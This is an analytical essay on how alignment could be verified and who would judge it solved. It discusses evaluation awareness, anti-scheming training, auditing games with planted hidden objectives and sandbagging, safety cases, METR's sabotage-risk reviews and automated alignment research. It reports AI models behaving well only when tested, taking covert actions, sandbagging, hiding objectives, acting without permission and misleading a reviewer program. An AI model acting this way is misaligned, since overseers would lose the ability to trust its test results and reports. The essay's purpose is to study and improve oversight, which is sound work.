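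Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by other AIs, supervised a stronger model. A critic replied that this worked because the people and the AIs were good at different things, which may no longer help when AIs are better at everything. Researchers can't fully settle whether it would still help until they have such AIs, but they can test it now with weaker supervisors.

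The two researchers also disagreed about whether people will learn from failures. Garriga-Alonso compared AI with bridges, because engineers use what they learn from one collapse to design better bridges. Hubinger feared that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could sabotage the research and pass on its own goals without anyone noticing a failure. Garriga-Alonso's comparison holds only if the failures are visible and people survive them.

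Others dispute even the claim about current models. Hubinger had written that he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection more than what a typical human would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, answered that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching a human in this respect. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about what the model would want if it had far more freedom and ability.

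Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article from early 2026, reports a similar range of views. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for supervising smarter AIs had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought safe AI was possible, a view consistent with Leike's that the problem is solvable, but he did not expect companies to build it without regulation.

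The later evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026), alignment was improving, but too slowly to keep up with the growing stakes. Singh quoted Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (*What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, September 2026). *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) mentions reports that models had disobeyed instructions during tests and, in some cases, hacked into real companies.

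In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seat belts or airbags, because the safeguards were missing. The comparison is a reasonable defence of products that have their safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of alignment, since a seat belt protects people in a crash without improving the driver.

### Alignment compared with other fields

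Researchers largely agree that they have no formal statement of the alignment problem that everyone accepts, but they disagree about whether they need one. Leike thinks researchers have made real progress by trial and error, but trial and error gives them no agreed point at which to stop.

Researchers partly agree on how hard it is to check a solution. They can measure known kinds of misbehaviour with fairly little effort. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods to reduce alignment failures such as deception, and that their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Leike and Hubinger agree that people will find checking much harder when they can't understand what an AI has done. Researchers disagree about whether other AIs can do the checking for them.

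People also disagree about whether faults will show up in use, as in the arguments about bridges and sabotage, and about who has a reason to look for them. Garriga-Alonso warns that safety researchers gain importance and job security if the problem seems large. But many of them work for companies that sell the models and benefit when the problem seems small.

Developers can withdraw a chatbot update, as OpenAI did, but they could not undo human extinction. People disagree about how likely such an irreversible failure is. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few organisations controlling AI.

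The standard of proof depends heavily on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a proposed solution had a 5% chance of failing, the bottom of Dalrymple's range for extinction. By the earlier formula, accepting it would be worthwhile on average only if a failure did less than 19 times as much harm as a success did good. Someone who thinks a failure could kill everyone would want much stronger evidence than someone who expects it to lead to a product recall.

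## Gathering evidence that an AI system is aligned

Engineers can expect a jet engine to behave much the same on a wing as on a test stand, but AI developers can't assume this about their models. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave well only when tested. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

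### Evaluation awareness

By the rule of three, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose instead that it recognises each test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't recognise the test, it fails with probability p, the same as in real use. A single test then reveals a failure with probability p(1 − r), so the chance that all n tests come out clean is

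(1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

The table applies the formula to 10,000 clean tests.

| Chance that the model recognises a test (r) | Tests it doesn't recognise, on average | Upper limit on its real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 30% |

For a model that does a million tasks a day, a limit of 0.03% allows up to 300 failures a day, and a limit of 3% allows 30,000. If r were 0.9999, the formula would give more than 100%, so the tests would set no limit.

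A developer who knew r could make up for it with more tests. With r at 0.99, a million clean tests would bring the limit back to 0.03%. But nobody knows r, and it probably differs between kinds of test. A week of work inside a company's computer systems is much harder to fake than a short conversation, and misbehaviour there would do the most damage.

The simplest way to estimate r is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions that it seems to be in a test. This can easily underestimate r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes what a model represents internally from what it puts into words.

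Researchers can also ask models directly whether they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is not quite r, because a model at work may never consider the question.

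A model's awareness that it is being tested also affects its behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as lying to a user or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer.

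It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement was real. Suppose, with invented values of r, that o3 recognised half the tests before the training and 90% afterwards, and took covert actions only in tests it did not recognise. Its rate of covert action in those unrecognised tests would have fallen from 26% to 4%. That is still a large improvement, but only about sixfold, compared with thirtyfold in the published figures.

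Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document from the same month describing the model's tests and known risks, reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. If the researchers have found the right patterns, suppressing them gives a rough idea of how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

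By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested had made some tests almost useless. Apollo tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model spoke of being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about its alignment without many more experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

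### From one model to the next

Even if a model cannot tell that it is being tested, the results apply only to that model. Anthropic also lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger and receive more training.

Developers often argue that a new model is probably aligned because it resembles an older one that was. Anthropic argued this about Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had private information about how the two models differed in scale and training, and it thought the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for experiments showing that similar changes had not affected models' behaviour in the past.

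A newer model can also be less well aligned. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

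People who expect to learn by iteration can point to the same case, because the tests caught the problem before the model reached the public. They argue that nobody can foresee how a new model will fail, so developers should release it to a few people, watch closely, and fix what goes wrong before going further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process for a model trained for very long tasks. Employees who used the model saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of each task from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

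The account supports iteration, since those tests would not exist if nobody had used the model. It also shows that the original tests were inadequate, and that OpenAI learned this only after it began using the model. The people using the model could see the failures, and the company could pause it in time. In the same month OpenAI learned from a failure that harmed another company, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

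Real use has one advantage over every test: the model is not being tested, so its good behaviour doesn't have to be discounted by the formula above. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But this record covers only failures that somebody would notice, and it is weak evidence about what a model would do given a rare chance to gain power.

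### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it. The game tests how well the second group can find faults, much as LIGO's scientists tested their own ability to detect signals by hiding a fake one in their data.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). When developers train a model, a second program called a reward model often scores its answers. Marks's team gave their model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting faults in the scoring. They invented 52 faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong, and trained the model on made-up documents that described these faults as research findings. They then trained it to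 exploit most of the faults. It also exploited the few they had left out, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit the objective when asked.

Four teams of auditors, who knew only that an AI model had something wrong with it, had up to three days to find the problem. The three teams that succeeded could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. They searched the data for suspicious documents, looked for telling patterns inside the model, and tried to expose the problem by talking to it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the problem.

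An auditing game gives an estimate of how often audits find a real fault, which is needed to work out how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a fault exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that audits never raise a false alarm. If audits find hidden objectives 75% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%. If they find them only 13% of the time, the chance is still about 8.8%. Three successes out of four are too few to tell a high detection rate from a low one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

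Researchers have since run more of these games, some with AI systems as the auditors. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI investigator solved the Marks team's game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigators. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It reports that a tool that performed well by itself did not always help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use it and how to interpret its output.

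The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its collaborators ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a single correct example brought out its full ability. But it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so auditors who treated any improvement as a sign of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged those models.

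Like LIGO's exercise, these games include only faults that somebody has thought of. In the Marks game, the training data included documents about the faults the model exploited, which gave the auditors something to search for. A model that picked up a goal by accident might have no such documents in its training data. The detection rates are therefore best read as optimistic estimates, though they are much more useful than no estimates at all.

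### Safety cases for AI

Tests and audits produce separate pieces of evidence, which someone has to combine into an argument about whether the system is safe. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil make this argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

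Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but restrictions and monitoring would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe, but it would not behave that way.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

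The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. Control may work for longer. A developer whose model could defeat its restrictions would have to argue that the model is trustworthy, and evaluation awareness weakens that argument the most.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four narrower claims support this claim. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how these models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. A later claim is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat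 likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Laying the argument out this way shows how much depends on each part. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it, giving a risk of 0.5%. If the behavioural tests were much less informative than the company thought, and the first figure should have been 10%, the risk would be 5% even with the safeguards, ten times the original estimate.

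OpenAI took up safety cases after its summer of incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only training, not how the model is used afterwards. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's processes included safety cases, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again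 before release.

Critics see several difficulties with AI safety cases, one of which is defining the context that a case covers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who want to rethink the foundations of these cases, write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that each one covers a system "in a given context". Engineers can describe the one context in which an oil platform operates, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every setting in advance, since the same model may write code for a bank and give medical advice. A developer could write separate cases for separate uses, but would then have to restrict users to those uses.

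As with the Nimrod, the developer writes the safety case and wants a favourable conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that if AI advances quickly, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that offer high assurance, because waiting until they could would mean falling behind competitors. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment counts somewhat against this, but that model had failed its tests, and Greenblatt's worry is about a model that passes tests too weak to show that it is safe. thezvi thought that OpenAI's proposals, fully carried out, would be far better than current practice but might still not be enough.

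### What METR's reviewers saw

A safety case is more convincing if someone outside the company that made it has tried to find flaws in it. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports and published the results, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, from early 2026, covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. METR read the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft review by one of the company's own teams. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

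METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It fully accepted Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight pathways and mostly accepted the other three, but it objected to the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth how evaluation awareness affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

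METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its employees, which METR doubted would catch a worrying new ability. METR wanted checkable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail. It gave a verdict of "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. This is a serious reservation because a clean alignment assessment is reassuring only if the model could not have faked it.

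One objection that METR rated as minor seems more important. Anthropic never said roughly how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would have counted against its conclusion. The report therefore has no acceptance criterion, and a reader can't tell what result would have led the company to decide that the model was dangerous.

Private access eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR downgraded one concern after receiving extra information about Anthropic's training environments. It also learned that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments had undetected faults too.

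The terms of access have varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence a little, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, just as they once saw mostly the psychology studies that had positive results.

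Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether it had redacted anything. METR and Anthropic disagreed more sharply in this review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research.

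The published findings let other people join the argument. When Anthropic decided later in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automated research, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, so it does not prove Anthropic wrong, but it gives the company a specific figure to respond to.

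So far, incidents have changed Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk more than reviewers have. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to what the company's models had done in cybersecurity tests. In the spring, METR had doubted that the alignment assessments would catch everything but still agreed with the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6.

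### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI systems take over part of alignment research, as Leike hopes, people will also have to judge how good that research is. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do a part of the work that is easy to measure.

Anthropic's August 2026 study that found a method against deception also covered nine other alignment failures, including power seeking, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and leaking private information. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model to stop showing the failure, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the model trained for about half an hour, and a separate program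 scored the model. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the scoring measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by fixing a single test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

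The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for giving in to users to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. They closed 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

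For comparison, 28 people with published work on these failures spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone. This is a form of the look-elsewhere effect, which physicists correct for.

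The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected any method that made Opus more aware of tests, since that would have been an easy way to raise its score. This is the most encouraging result for Leike's plan because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, but the audit measured only the ten failures that Sonnet had worked on.

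A later check flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of these methods was among the study's reported results. However, Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the code, and the judge that confirmed the cheating, so a blind spot could have affected all three. The study warns that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

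People could in principle check the work themselves, and the short papers are meant to help them do so. Reading all 1,601 papers at half an hour each would take one person about 20 working weeks, without rerunning any experiments. For these ten failures, human checking may not be necessary, because the hidden benchmark provides a fairly independent check.

The harder cases are those without a benchmark. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that an automated researcher can be dangerous where success depends on fallible human judgement, because its mistakes may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, which includes supervising an AI system whose answers people can't evaluate. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents outperformed people at a small version of this problem,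 in which a strong model learns only from a weaker one's supervision. Researchers can score such an experiment because they know the right answers, which they withhold from the strong model, but nobody would have the answers for a system that really was beyond human understanding.

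## Who would judge that alignment is solved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would also require the team to "convince the machine learning and safety community" that it had succeeded. If the team could not become highly confident in a solution, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

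Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and gave its deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, according to a summary of a CNBC report in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI dissolves Superalignment AI safety team*. As a result, nobody got as far as applying the criterion.

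One clear merit of the criterion was that OpenAI could not meet it just by convincing itself. But OpenAI did not define the community or say how many of its members had to be convinced.

### Who belongs to the community

Machine-learning researchers far outnumber AI safety researchers. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 machine-learning researchers were convinced that alignment was solved, but only 200 of 500 safety researchers were. A survey that pooled the two groups would find 88% agreement, although most of the safety researchers were unconvinced. If each group had to be convinced separately, the same answers would not be enough to judge alignment solved.

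The specialists may not be the better judges, because they are partly self-selected, as in climate science, and some may leave when they change their minds. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. If everyone who came to agree with him also quit, the remaining specialists would look more and more sceptical without any new evidence. A survey could reduce this effect by including people who recently left the field.

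### Journals and forums

Alignment researchers have long reviewed one another's work online. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, thought a forum could review work faster and more comprehensively than a journal or conference (quoted in Pablo, 2022). The founders of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, think online review has been very uneven, because a few papers attract deep scrutiny but experts often review only the most popular work. A claim to have solved alignment would certainly find readers, but some of the smaller results it relied on might never have been read carefully.

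The Alignment Journal started with eight senior editors, who decide appeals together. They judge whether a paper is correct, improves understanding, and is valuable to other researchers. They want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They also invite refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees.

This makes the journal suitable for examining a general theory of alignment, but less so for a claim that a particular AI system is aligned. The editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most capable models but reject tests of a model's behaviour that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

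Unlike most journals, this one planned to pay its referees, roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and extra for finishing early or writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers would be paid for careful work whatever they concluded, so they would have no financial reason to favour either verdict, but they would also earn no bonus for finding a fatal error. Authors who could not accept the summary could withdraw the paper, in which case the journal would publish nothing and readers might never learn of the criticism.

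### The ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a prize contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

ARC's main example is a diamond in a room with a camera. An AI system called the predictor has learned to predict what the camera will show. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, then takes the real one. The predictor may have inferred the theft, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

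To find out what the predictor knows, developers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about the room. They can reward its answers only when they can check them. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator reports what the predictor knows, so it would say that the diamond is gone.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it would say that the diamond is safe.

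The task in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest was to find a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, but entrants could win a prize without a full solution. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described, and $50,000 for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

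The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC had a counterexample for each of the main types of proposal.

One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answers abruptly when the situation had changed only slightly. For example, a thief might put the screen up faster in each of a series of thefts, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator would report both. A human simulator would report the ninth but say that the diamond was safe in the tenth. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor only slightly but can make the sentence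 describe a completely different room, so the penalty could fall on the direct translator instead.

Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, hoping that an initially honest reporter would need only small changes to stay honest. Garriga-Alonso's later argument that each aligned model could supervise a slightly smarter one relies on a similar hope. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that learns an entirely new way of predicting the world. Translating the new method honestly might be much harder than simulating a person, so training could favour simulation for that part of the job.

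These counterexamples show that the strategies could fail, but ARC acknowledged that such situations might never arise in practice, so it might have rejected a strategy that would work on every AI system anybody builds. It might also have accepted a flawed strategy, because it was looking for one to which it could think of no counterexample. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of evidence, but many independent people try to break a cipher, whereas ARC set the problem, looked for the flaws and judged the entries.

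ARC wrote that in judging the contest it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves, and had no time to correct its mistakes. These flaws matter less than they would have for the Longitude Act, since ARC mainly wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to work on it. But a prize for solving alignment would need firmer rules and a judge other than the organisation that wrote the problem.

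### Panels, evaluators and auditors

An expert panel could weigh evidence from many sources. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already brings together about a hundred experts to assess published research on AI risks, with advisers nominated by some thirty governments. It could state how strong the evidence for a proposed solution was and how much experts agreed, as the IPCC does for climate change. However, much of the evidence about the most capable models belongs to the companies that built them, so a panel that reads only published research would not see it.

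Outside evaluators such as METR have seen some of this private evidence when companies allowed it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who was present during training could see unfavourable results before anyone decided what to publish. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can change the terms or stop inviting them.

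A law could require outside audits, and Illinois legislators took up the idea in a bill called SB 315. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but can't certify that a superintelligent AI is aligned until there is a written standard for what that requires. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because a firm that depends on an AI company for income has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

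### Forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions must say in advance how they will decide the answer. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* asks whether people will solve the problem of controlling AI before anyone creates "weak" artificial general intelligence, a system with broad but limited abilities. Its 212 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 4.5%, so a minority must have been much more optimistic.

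The 1% is the forecasters' probability that the control problem would be solved before weak general intelligence arrived, so it doesn't measure how hard they thought the problem was. Someone who expected weak general intelligence within a few years could give a low probability even if they thought the control problem would be solved soon afterwards.

*Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a question on a prediction market, is closer to OpenAI's criterion. It is due to be decided a year after artificial general intelligence arrives, and the answer depends on whether leading researchers and AIs say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Its author plans to decide mainly by asking three leading AI systems, using a prompt that sets the threshold at 90% of the leading AI developers. Traders put the chance of such a consensus at 35%.

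That rule is more definite than OpenAI's, but it relies on the wrong judges. The developers would be judging whether they could safely continue their own work, and the AI systems would be helping to decide whether people could trust AI systems. This does little harm in a play-money market, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule that governed whether anyone could build a superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

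The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep control.

The Statement eventually collected more than 71,000 signatures. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and political figures from the left and right. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. These figures show support for imposing a ban, but not what would persuade the same people to lift it. The Statement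 also names nobody to decide when its conditions have been met.

An independent body could decide in stages whether alignment is solved. It could draw up a list of experts before any company claimed a solution, publish the evidence for the claim, and pay critics to look for faults in it for a year or more. It could then hold a secret ballot of the experts and publish the results separately for each field and type of employer.

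The wording of the ballot would matter a great deal. Suppose every expert thought there was a 5% chance that a superintelligence would escape human control. If the ballot asked whether they expected it to be safe, all of them could honestly say yes, and the body would announce unanimous agreement despite the 5% chance of disaster. It would be better to ask each expert for a probability and set the highest acceptable risk beforehand.

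That limit might be extremely low. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids. Making a 5% risk a million times smaller would leave a risk of one in 20 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take about 60 million independent trials without a failure, so experts would have to rely on theory and indirect evidence.

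The experts would also have to predict how people will behave, because the Statement's condition is that superintelligence "will be done" safely. An expert could be sure that a method works but doubt that every company would use it. Consensus about the method would then not be enough, and political scientists might need a vote alongside computer scientists.

### Consensus that never forms, or forms wrongly

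One objection to the Statement is that such a consensus may never form. Some researchers doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence, and a threshold of 95% would let a small group of them keep the ban in place indefinitely. The ban would also prevent researchers from gathering the most direct evidence, since they could not build a superintelligence and study it. If researchers wrongly rejected a safe method, people would lose its benefits.

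Supporters of the ban can reply that the people who want to build something so dangerous should have to persuade everyone else, and that researchers could keep testing methods on less capable systems. These are good reasons to wait, but they don't settle when the wait should end. The body that ran the ballot could help by asking dissenters which claim they rejected and what evidence would change their minds. It should still count dissenters who have no test to suggest, because a danger can be real before anyone knows how to test for it.

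A consensus could also form too easily. AI companies employ many of the people who know the most capable models best, and some of those people own shares that would become more valuable if the ban ended. Suppose 60 of the 100 experts on the list own such shares and all 60 vote to lift the ban. With a threshold of 75%, only 15 of the 40 independent experts would have to agree. If the rule also required 75% of the independent experts to agree, 30 of them would have to.

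Employees do not always side with their employers. Leike and Hubinger, both at Anthropic, have written that alignment is unsolved. But Anthropic could keep building more capable models whatever they wrote, and it would be harder for them to say the same thing if saying it could stop the work.

Experts may also share a mistake for reasons unrelated to money. By the time anyone claims to have solved alignment, experts will probably use AI systems to read the evidence and check the arguments. If most of them use the same few models, they could all miss the same errors.

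A stricter rule could cause a permanent deadlock, but it is easier to defend because people could lift a ban that had lasted too long but might not be able to undo a false acceptance. This argument assumes that governments can enforce the ban. If they cannot, the developers who ignore it might be those who care least about safety.

The table lists what a process for recognising a solution would need and what existed by late 2026.

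| Function | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criterion | OpenAI's footnote, the Statement's two conditions and several researchers' definitions, none of them generally accepted | Proposed |
| Independent access | Reviews by METR and others on terms agreed with the companies; pledges to admit embedded evaluators | In place for some models, by permission |
| Reward for refutation | A journal that invites refutations; occasional prizes such as ARC's | In place on a small scale |
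| Decision rule | No agreed list of experts, threshold or body to announce a verdict | Missing |
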